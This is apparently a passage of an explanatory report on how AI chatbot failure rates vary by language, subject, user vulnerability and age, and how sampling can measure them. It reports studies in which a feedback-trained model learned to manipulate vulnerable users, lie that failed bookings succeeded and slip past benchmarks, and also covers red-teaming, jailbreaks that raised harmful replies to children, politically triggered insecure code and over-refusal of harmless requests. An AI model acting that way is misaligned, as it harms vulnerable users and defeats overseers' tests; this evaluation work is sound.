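The samples are also tiny. With 14 requests per language, a single request changes the refusal rate by seven percentage points. If the model refused 5 of the Igala requests and 8 of the Yoruba ones, the 95% confidence intervals for the true refusal rates are 13% to 65% for Igala and 29% to 82% for Yoruba. Chance in the choice of requests probably doesn't fully explain the drop from English to Igala, but it could easily explain the order of the four languages.

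### Responses that miss the question

The two studies also counted failures differently. Faruna counted anything other than a refusal, and Zhang and colleagues counted only responses with usable help. The two rules give the same result if a model always either refuses or helps. In a language that it barely understands, though, a model may do neither and produce something off the point. Take some invented figures for 100 harmful requests in each of two languages:

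| | Refuses | Helps with the harm | Misses the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Another language | 50 | 6 | 44 |

The failure rate rises from 10% in English to 50% in the other language if every response except a refusal counts as a failure, but it falls from 8% to 6% if only harmful help counts. A tester could also exclude the off-target responses, as Zhang and colleagues did with the 0.7% of responses that were invalid or missing. The rate is then 8% in English and 11% in the other language.

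Recent tests in African languages suggest that off-target responses are common. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, which native speakers reviewed and labeled. When models didn't help with a harmful request, it was often because they failed to produce coherent text, not because they refused. Separate "guardrail" models, which are meant to flag unsafe messages, also did badly. Nearly half scored 53% or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, where guessing would score about 50%.

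According to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), three open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, never refused a Yoruba prompt. When the models did little harm, it was often because they hadn't understood the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the prompts well and was rarely harmful in any of the three languages tested, so better comprehension doesn't have to make a model less safe.

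*TukaBench* (2026), another test for African languages, counts harmful and off-target responses separately. The combined total was higher in languages with less data, a pattern that neither count showed clearly on its own. When the prompts were harmless, off-target responses were also more common in African languages than in English.

Most speakers of these languages ask ordinary questions, so the failure they are most likely to encounter is an off-target answer. Suppose all 500 of group C's weekly failures in the invented service are off-target answers. A developer who counts only harmful content would record a failure rate of 0% for C, and an overall rate of 0.064% instead of 0.114%.

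### Refusing too little or too much

A model can also look safe in a language because it refuses more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the developer's tests of the model, includes results by language for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Language | Harmful requests not handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
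| English | 1.63% | 0.39% |
| French | 0.84% | 0.61% |
| Russian | 0.80% | 0.40% |
| Chinese | 0.64% | 0.57% |
| Korean | 0.49% | 0.81% |
| Hindi | 0.41% | 1.11% |
| Arabic | 0.29% | 1.09% |

Opus 4.6 failed on harmful requests more than five times as often in English as in Arabic, which fits the Stanford finding that some models are least safe in English. But it also refused harmless requests nearly three times as often in Arabic and Hindi as in English, so someone who asks only harmless questions is worse off in Hindi than in English. The model seems more cautious in Arabic and Hindi, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. All seven languages in the table have a great deal of written material, so the results are little help in predicting failure rates in languages with much less, such as Yoruba or Igala.

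Answers can also differ between languages even when none of them is a failure. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* compared 309,815 conversations in 20 languages, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users themselves expressed. Claude's answers leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most toward rigor in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan in different languages could therefore get different impressions of how good it is.

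These differences are in tone and emphasis and don't predict the failure rates above. Answers leaned most toward caution in English and toward deference in Arabic, yet Opus 4.6 refused more readily in Arabic. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models compared, also assigned the value labels. Anthropic checked the method on 800 translated conversations but couldn't rule out remaining bias between languages, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

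### Controlled substances

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview's failure rate hardly varied by language but varied greatly by subject. The model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, about 1.4 percentage points less than Opus 4.6. Nearly all of that gap came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6.

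If the whole gap came from a category in which the failure rate rose by at least 20 points, that category could have made up at most about 7% of the test. It would account for between 1.4 and 1.8 points of the overall 2.16% failure rate, or roughly two-thirds to five-sixths of all failures. On everything else, the model would have failed less than 1% of the time.

Anthropic had only just added the illegal substances category. A second test used harder requests but included none about illegal substances, and the model responded harmlessly 99.14% of the time, much like its predecessors. The failure rate was less than half that on the first test because the second test left out the model's weakest subject.

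The 25% is the failure rate for requests that break Anthropic's rules, not for all conversations about drugs. Few people could have encountered these failures, because Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the same weakness and describes how it occurs. The model tends to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details, presented as harm reduction. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly. Many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use, and a public health worker might well have accepted some of them.

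Failure rates also vary with how people reach the model. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API with no system prompt, and to 99.53% with the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. The failure rate was therefore about 11 times higher through the API. Anthropic's additional safeguards were off in both cases.

### Questions that nearly every model gets wrong

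A failure rate for a whole subject can be too broad to show where the failures occur. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could seriously harm a patient if a doctor acted on them, and a second radiologist labeled the options independently as a check. Without outside information, the models chose these high-risk options 12.0% of the time on average.

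More than half of the models chose a high-risk option on 15 of the 200 questions. On the worst one, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option. The published counts for the 15 questions add up to 374 high-risk errors, out of about 816 on all 200, so 7.5% of the questions produced about 46% of the high-risk errors. The models made a high-risk error 73% of the time on these 15 questions and 7% of the time on the other 185.

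Nearly all of the 15 questions asked for a diagnosis, but they concerned the chest, brain, abdomen and skeleton, so a breakdown by body part would spread them among much easier ones. Broadwater's repeated tests showed that a model tends to fail on the same prompts each time. Here, different models failed on the same questions, so a doctor who asked one of these questions would gain little by switching models.

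Asking several models wouldn't reliably help either. Wind and colleagues formed teams of three models that decided by majority vote. Without outside information, all three models chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of the questions, and their agreement might reassure a doctor.

Giving the models a short explanation by a clinician helped much more, reducing the rate of high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. But the clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote these explanations, so a hospital couldn't expect the same gain. With passages retrieved automatically from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, the rate fell only to 9.6%.

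These were test questions, so the share of radiologists' real questions that are this difficult could be much higher or lower than 7.5%. A question that all 34 models get wrong may have a mistake in its answer key, so the worst cases are worth rechecking before treating them as a weakness of the models.

### Code for a client in Tibet

The system prompt of claude.ai made Fable 5.1 safer, but a few words in a system prompt can also make a model less safe. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The security company combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, most of which described the client. A version could name a kind of organization, such as a bank or a healthcare provider, and a place or group, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs.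 CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

The client descriptions had nothing to do with the coding tasks, so they should have made no difference. With no description, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the client was described as an industrial control system "based in Tibet", the rate was 27.2%. If one request in a thousand carried the Tibet description and the rest had none, the overall rate would rise only from 19% to 19.008%. Another model graded the responses, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 responses that a person also scored.

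DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always agreed. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model directly, so an outside filter can't have caused the refusals.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained its model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for this may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative. Insecure code would then be an unintended side effect. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow behavior makes a model worse at unrelated things. CrowdStrike has no information about how DeepSeek trained the model, so it offers this only as a possible explanation.

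Some of the increase may have nothing to do with politics. Unlike the baseline, the prompt with the 27.2% rate mentions both Tibet and an industrial control system, and CrowdStrike gives no rate for an industrial control system outside Tibet. The company does report that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, but among prompts with such mentions, it publishes a vulnerability rate only for this one.

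Each description also received only 250 responses. If the baseline is the single version with no description, the comparison is between about 68 vulnerable responses and about 48. If the responses are independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about once in 35 comparisons. With 120 descriptions, three or four such gaps would be likely even if none of the descriptions had any effect. Comparing a thousand responses for an industrial control system in Tibet with a thousand for one with no location would probably show whether the word "Tibet" makes the difference.

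## Failure rates by user vulnerability and age

A message may give no sign that its author is 13 years old, deep in debt or thinking about suicide, so a developer can easily misjudge which conversations come from such users. A model may still respond differently to these users, because it can detect cues that nobody has labeled.

### How training can single out a few users

Chatbot developers usually pay people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to give answers that earn high ratings. Ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, cost nothing. But some users might approve of an answer that harms them, such as encouragement to start drinking again. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a model on user ratings.

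The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by a language model, which also rated its replies. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the next round began with the updated model. The conversations covered four situations: personal problems that people might take to a therapist, travel bookings that failed because of a technical error, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

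In the first experiments, harmful replies could earn good ratings from all the simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence, and telling customers that failed bookings had succeeded. Nobody had shown it how to manipulate people. Its replies varied at random, and each round made the higher-rated ones more common.

Most real people with a serious problem would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior. Williams, Carroll and colleagues therefore split the users in the therapy conversations into a small "gameable" group, who gave good ratings when the chatbot supported a harmful wish, and a larger group, who did not. Each conversation began with background on the user, which hinted that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged harmful behavior in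 that group and gave everyone else normal advice. The result held even when the background did not describe gameable users as gullible.

Some invented approval rates show why training favors this outcome.

| The model encourages harmful wishes in | Approval, other 98% | Approval, gameable 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Everybody | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Gameable users only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

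If the model can tell the groups apart, targeting earns the most approval regardless of the gameable group's size. With 0.1% of users gameable, it would still earn more approval, at 80.01% compared with 79.95%. A smaller group provides less training signal, but in the experiments the effect showed little sign of weakening as the group shrank.

A model like this could have a very low overall failure rate. Even if it failed gameable users every time, it would fail in only 2% of therapy conversations. If therapy conversations made up 1% of all traffic, these failures would add 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate.

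Standard tests often missed the change too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran their trained models on two benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the one trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. This is probably because the benchmark questions don't contain the cues that set off the harmful behavior.

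Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful advice, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the fix worked. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more in some situations. In the booking conversations, though, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

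These experiments show what training does if some users reward harmful advice. They don't show how many real people would reward it, because Williams, Carroll and colleagues built that behavior into the simulated users. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the models were small, although harmful behavior rose in much the same way in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

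Williams, Carroll and colleagues cite a study of real people by Wen and colleagues (2024), which found that training on human ratings can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. This supports the idea that models learn to mislead the people who rate them. It is weaker evidence that they learn to target particular people, because a model generally has no information about the individual paid rater who will judge its answer.

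### How common are users in crisis?

Tests for such failures need to include conversations with vulnerable people. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its routine tests of new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, in addition to the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

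These shares correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users cited in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026). The April 2026 article still relied on OpenAI's October estimates. OpenAI had warned that those estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed, so the same percentages may not apply to today's larger number of users.

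OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The 0.15% figure for users includes only explicit signs, so the two figures differ in which signs they include as well as in whether they are shares of messages or users.

A detector for rare conversations can also flag more false cases than real ones, as OpenAI points out. Suppose group C in the invented service consists of people in crisis, and the developer's detector catches 90% of their conversations but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's. It flags 4,500 of C's 5,000 conversations and 9,950 others, so fewer than a third of the flagged conversations come from C. The group would seem to make up 1.4% of use instead of 0.5%. If the detector is no more likely to flag a failed conversation than a successful one, the failure rate among flagged conversations would be about 3.2%, although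 C's true rate is 10%. The developer would discover the problem by reading a few hundred random flagged conversations.

OpenAI used more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic to measure how well ChatGPT responds to such users. The table compares an updated version of GPT-5 with the previous version. The drops in failures on the hard tests are calculated from the published scores, and the drops in real traffic are OpenAI's own estimates.

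| Topic | Acceptable answers on hard test, previous → updated | Drop in failures, hard test | Drop in failures, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | 80% |

The updated model failed on 9% of the test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it states that the error rates are not representative of ordinary traffic. The 9% is therefore not the share of people who mention suicide to ChatGPT and get a bad answer. Difficult conversations are useful for testing because a test that every version passes can't show which version is better.

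Suppose 5% of real conversations about suicide are as hard as the test, and the other 95% are more straightforward and fail 0.2% of the time. The failure rate for all of them would be

0.05 × 9% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.64%.

The real rate is probably below 9% for this reason, but this isn't certain, because real conversations may be difficult in ways the test's designers didn't think of.

The hard tests don't reliably show the size of an improvement either. On mental health, failures fell by 89% in the test but by an estimated 65% in real traffic. For real traffic, OpenAI published only reductions, not failure rates, so the 65% drop could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

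The scores also depend on what counts as a good answer. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. But the experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was acceptable, so a difference of a few percentage points between automated scores above 90% may mean little.

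### The same advice for different people

OpenAI's tests cover people whose messages show signs of a crisis, but other vulnerable people send messages that look like anyone else's. For example, advice to skip breakfast may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone who takes insulin, who may not mention their diabetes when they ask.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They used Reddit posts to produce 48 questions about health and personal finance that anyone might ask, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little social support.

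OpenAI's o3 model then graded each answer for safety, from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The grade was based on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. In one version, the model graded the answer for a generic user, and in the other, for the person in a particular profile.

Graded without a user profile, the answers scored about 5, which means "safe". For highly vulnerable people, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", across all three models and both subjects. For people of medium vulnerability, health advice dropped to about 4, while financial advice stayed at about 5. For the least vulnerable people, the answers scored between 5 and 6, so grading without a profile slightly underrated their safety.

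A model can't tailor its advice to facts it doesn't have, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the questions included some facts about the user. Each user profile had 14 items, such as income and debt. For each theme, 100 regular users of language models ranked the items by how likely they were to mention them, and ten professionals ranked them by importance for safe advice. The two groups' rankings were surprisingly similar, with an average of 4.5 of the top five items in common for health and 3.75 for finance.

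Kempermann and colleagues then added one, three or five items from the user's profile to each question. This helped highly vulnerable people most, raising scores for them from about 3 to almost 4, but that was still about a point below the score for a generic user. One possible reason is that the judge had the whole profile while the models had at most five items from it. The models may also have used too little of the information they had. Giving them the full profile would help separate these explanations.

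The two-point drop is only as reliable as the judge that graded the answers, and no panel of doctors or financial advisers checked its grades. Kempermann and colleagues refined the judge's instructions by studying its reasoning on trial examples, and they consider its consistent results across models and subjects preliminary evidence that it is reliable. But the same judge graded every answer, so the same pattern would appear if it tended to mark down any answer paired with a vulnerable user's profile. Vulnerable people plausibly face more risk from generic advice, but experts would need to confirm how much more, as Kempermann and colleagues recommend.

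The experiments also used single questions, whereas real users may reveal more about themselves over a long conversation or through a chatbot's memory of earlier ones. When they don't, a detector that reads messages can't flag them because their messages look ordinary, and even methods that search for unlabeled groups need some trace of the group in the data.

### Which accounts belong to teenagers?

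Developers often have a user's age on record, but people can enter a false birth date. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. If an account is registered to an adult, OpenAI tries to predict the user's real age from signals such as conversation topics and the times of day the user is active.

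The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested these protections through its Youth AI Safety Institute and published the results in October as the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) gives a fuller account from inside the institute. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in a reply, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version.

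*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) includes OpenAI's response that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. Until then, users get some added protections, but weaker ones than in the teen version. The one-week test therefore shows that a 13-year-old could spend at least a week without the full protections, but not that OpenAI would never have recognized these accounts.

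Classing teenagers as adults also distorts the failure rates. Suppose group C in the invented service consists of teenagers, and half of their 5,000 conversations come from accounts classed as adult. If 4% of conversations fail on the accounts recognized as teenagers' and 16% fail on the accounts classed as adult, C's failure rate is still 10%. But the developer's figures would show a 4% failure rate for teenagers, based on 100 failures. The developer would count the other 400 failures as adult ones, which would raise the adult failure rate only from 0.064% to 0.104%.

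### Simulated teenagers in crisis

The institute also tested accounts registered to teenagers. It ran a full set of tests in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts across both rounds. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, researchers choose prompts by drawing on expert advice, existing benchmarks and real conversations between children, and by playing teenagers who range from curious to vulnerable to provocative. They often send the same prompt several times because the replies vary.

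ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and after the launch it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But Fowler reports that when clinical reviewers thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in only 23% of its replies, down from 33% before the launch. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. The institute says ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals, so the institute presumably accepted other kinds of referral besides a hotline.

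The institute used the same prompts in both rounds, so a change in the mix of prompts can't explain the decline. Other changes to ChatGPT between the rounds might explain it, or it might be due to chance if the reviewers marked only a few prompts. A gap of at least ten points in the hotline figures would arise by chance about one time in nine with 100 independent replies in each round, and about one time in 600 with 400 in each.

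OpenAI replied that its larger-scale data shows an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18 over the same period. Both findings could be correct. The number of displays could rise because more teenagers use ChatGPT or because more of them bring up a crisis, even while the share of crisis conversations in which ChatGPT shows a hotline falls. OpenAI would have to publish the number of crisis conversations as well as the number of displays to settle the question.

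The two sides also disagree about alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and none triggered an alert. The institute's wider testing produced four alerts, all for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. If each new account had a 50% chance of triggering an alert, the chance of getting no alerts from 13 accounts would be about 1 in 8,000.

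The failures are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the timing of the tests could explain them. OpenAI says that linking two accounts can take several hours. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), it argued that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active. Fowler counters that the institute also saw failures well after that period.

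The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk". Its ratings combine the severity of possible harms with their likelihood, and a severe harm can earn this rating even if it is infrequent. The institute doesn't average its scores, because strengths in some areas would then offset failures in "life-or-death ones". It sets a threshold of 95% for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis, and ChatGPT fell short of 95% on three of the five severe harms tested. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute's funders include the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, but the institute states that it has full editorial control over its results.

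*OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes another test, from November 2026, in which the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Harm judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children to be harmful. The figure rose to 82% when testers used simple techniques to get around the safeguards. The harmful responses included ways to self-harm and a goodbye letter for a 13-year-old.

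The group had run a similar test in 2025, when news coverage called it the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It prepared 20 prompts for each fictional teenager, collected 1,200 responses, and judged 638 of them (53%) harmful (Education Week, 2025). PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity before giving detailed plans for it. A more lenient grading rule might therefore have given a lower figure. The drop from 53% to 41% would be evidence of progress only if both tests used comparable prompts and the same grading rule.

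None of these percentages measure the share of teenagers' conversations that go wrong. Testers choose prompts to probe for failures, and every prompt counts equally, however rarely real teenagers send anything like it. The jump from 41% to 82% shows how much the choice of prompts matters. The people writing the prompts also aren't teenagers. In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, Torney acknowledges on the institute's behalf that a researcher with a test account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product".

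To turn the 41% into a rate for all teenagers, we would need to know what share of their messages resemble the test prompts. If one message in 2,000 did, and ChatGPT responded as it did in the test, about 0.02% of teenagers' messages would get a harmful response of this kind. If one in 50 did, the figure would be about 0.8%. OpenAI could estimate the share from its traffic, but if it relied on its age labels, it would miss teenagers whose accounts it classes as adult.

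## What a sample of all traffic can show about a small group

Developers can find out how often a model fails in ordinary use by grading a random sample of real conversations. A random sample contains each kind of conversation about as often as it occurs, unlike a set of prompts designed to provoke failures. It therefore gives a good estimate of the overall failure rate but includes very few conversations from a small group.

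### No failures in 10,000 conversations

Suppose a developer grades 10,000 random conversations and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a model that rarely fails might get through 10,000 conversations by luck. If the true rate is p, each conversation has a 1 − p chance of going well, and n independent conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

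(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and use it for samples of more than 30.

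If 10,000 random conversations contain no failures, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.03%. But group C in the invented service makes up only 0.5% of conversations, so only about 50 of the 10,000 come from C, and its upper bound is 3/50, or 6%. Dividing the overall bound by C's share gives the same figure, because 3/10,000 divided by 0.005 is 3/50. To get C's bound down to 0.03%, the developer would need 10,000 conversations from C with no failures. Collecting that many through random sampling would take about two million conversations, which is two weeks of the service's entire traffic.

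Rarer groups fare worse. A random sample of 10,000 ChatGPT users would include about seven of the 0.07% who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the model treated all seven well, its failure rate for such users could still be as high as 35%. (The rule of three is too rough for such a small sample, so this figure comes from the exact equation.)

A small sample can also contain no failures when one group has a high failure rate. The invented service fails in 0.114% of conversations, so a sample of 1,000 has a 32% chance of containing no failures. The developer could then report an upper bound of 0.3% on the overall failure rate, although the service fails in 10% of conversations from C. With only about five conversations from C in the sample, the exact upper bound for that group would be 45%.

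When a sample does contain failures, the upper bound is the highest failure rate at which a sample of that size would still have that few failures 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it, with a matching lower bound, to harmful output from language models. A typical sample of 10,000 conversations from the invented service would have about 11 failures, five of them among the 50 conversations from C. The upper bound would be 0.18% overall and about 20% for C, and the lower bound for C would be about 4%. Fifty conversations are therefore enough to show that C is doing much worse than average, but would be too few to establish that C was doing well if it were.

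*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that if a harm is rare enough for a given maximum number of trials, a test with no harmful responses can't be informative evidence of safety, however diverse its prompts. Counting borderline responses as harmful can help, because it raises the rate the test has to detect. But for a claim about one group, only trials from that group count toward the maximum.

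All these bounds assume independent draws. Suppose C's failures all come from 50 of its 500 users, whose dialect the model handles poorly. If the developer picks five of C's users at random and grades all ten conversations each of them had that week, there is a 59% chance that none of the five speaks the dialect. The developer would see 50 conversations with no failures and might wrongly apply the 6% bound. If the 50 conversations were drawn separately, the chance of including no dialect speakers would be about 0.5%.

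### Dividing 10,000 draws among three groups

In stratified sampling, the developer sorts conversations into groups and then decides how many to draw from each. To get a bound of 0.03% on C's failure rate, the developer would need 10,000 conversations from C instead of two million from all traffic. The developer can still estimate the overall failure rate by weighting each group's sampled rate by its share of real traffic. But the developer has to know each conversation's group before grading it, and it is much easier to identify a conversation's language than to tell whether the user is a teenager with an adult account.

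There are three common ways to divide the draws. Proportional allocation gives each group its share of traffic, and equal allocation gives every group the same number. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, minimizes the error in the overall rate. When each conversation either fails or doesn't, it makes a group's number of draws proportional to

share × √(p × (1 − p)),

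where p is the group's failure rate. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much the results vary from one conversation to the next. Nearly every conversation in A goes well, so grading one more adds little information, while results in C vary much more. For A, B and C, the formula gives 0.0219, 0.0015 and 0.0015. C's value is about 6% of the total, so C gets about 6% of the draws, or twelve times its share.

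| Allocation | Draws from A | Draws from B | Draws from C | Error in overall rate | Error in C's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,800 | 150 | 50 | 0.033 points | 4.2 points |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0.038 points | 0.5 points |
| Neyman | 8,800 | 600 | 600 | 0.025 points | 1.2 points |

The errors are standard errors in percentage points. An estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the true rate.

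Neyman allocation is the best choice for a developer who only wants the overall rate. Proportional allocation would need about 17,600 draws to match Neyman's precision, but it doesn't require knowing the groups' failure rates. Equal allocation is best for comparing groups or setting a similar upper bound for each, but it gives the least precise estimate of the overall rate.

The benefit of Neyman allocation depends on how much the groups differ. In the invented service, it nearly halves the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) compared with simple random sampling. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports a smaller gain on MMLU-Redux, a benchmark of exam questions. An approximate version reduced the mean squared error by about 16%, while equal and proportional allocation each reduced it by about 9%.

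The formula also requires the failure rates that the developer is trying to measure. The developer could estimate them from a small pilot sample, but a pilot of ten conversations from C has a 35% chance of containing no failures. If it contained none, the developer would estimate C's standard deviation as zero and sample no more conversations from C.

In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) simulated this problem with five groups whose error rates ranged from 2% to 35%. Two methods that relied on estimates from a small pilot had mean squared errors about 4 to 79 times that of ideal Neyman allocation. Equal allocation, which needs no pilot, had a mean squared error at most 1.5 times that of the ideal.

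Their own method stayed within about 15% of the ideal. Before each draw, it randomly picks a plausible standard deviation for every group, then samples the group where one more result would reduce the error most if those values were right. A group with few draws has a wide range of plausible values, so one unlucky pilot sample is unlikely to exclude it permanently.

Standard deviations estimated from automatic scores can also be wrong. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), one group of answers had automatic scores so close to the maximum that the allocation rule cut its quota from 25 human labels to five, although people gave only 77% of its answers a positive label.

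Even with perfect information, Neyman allocation can draw too few conversations from a small group, because it is designed to estimate the average. If C failed as rarely as A, it would get only 50 draws, too few to show that its failure rate was low. Morikawa and colleagues warn about this and recommend a minimum quota for each group. In the invented service, drawing 300 conversations each from B and C and 9,400 from A would keep the error in the overall rate at 0.026 points, almost as low as with Neyman allocation. If all 300 conversations from either small group were clean, the upper bound on that group's failure rate would be 1%.

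### Many groups from one sample

Dividing the draws in advance is awkward when a developer wants failure rates by country, language, subject and age, because each conversation belongs to several groups at once. The social network Pinterest handles a similar problem with a single daily sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content.

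Pinterest is more likely to sample items that have many views or that its safety models score as risky. Every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection, which makes this a probability sample. Analysts correct for the uneven chances by giving more weight to items that were less likely to be selected. Of two items with the same number of views, one with ten times the chance of selection counts a tenth as much. In three policy areas, samples drawn using the risk scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. Analysts can also break the same sample down by country or by the age of the content.

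An AI developer could sample conversations in the same way, but each group would still have only the sampled conversations that happened to come from it. Risk scores may also be least helpful for the groups that most need them. If the safety model gives low scores to failures in C's language, the sample will include few of them, and each will carry a large weight. The estimate for C would be right on average but could vary widely from day to day. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, relying too heavily on the risk score made the confidence interval for the overall rate 2.9 times as wide as relying on it moderately.

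Checking more groups also makes it more likely that at least one bound is wrong. Suppose a developer grades 300 conversations from each of 50 groups. Any group with no failures in its sample has an upper bound of 3/300, or 1%. But if all 50 groups really failed just over 1% of the time, two or three would probably have no failures in their samples by luck, and the developer would be wrong to report that their failure rates were below 1%.

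To have 95% confidence that all 50 bounds are right, the developer can divide the 5% risk of error among them, allowing each a 0.1% chance of error instead of 5%. This works even if the groups overlap, because the chance that at least one bound is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Since ln(0.001) is about −6.9, the rule of three becomes 6.9/n, and the bound for a group with no observed failures rises from 1% to about 2.3%. Lowering it to 1% again would require about 690 conversations per group, unless the developer can pool data between similar groups.

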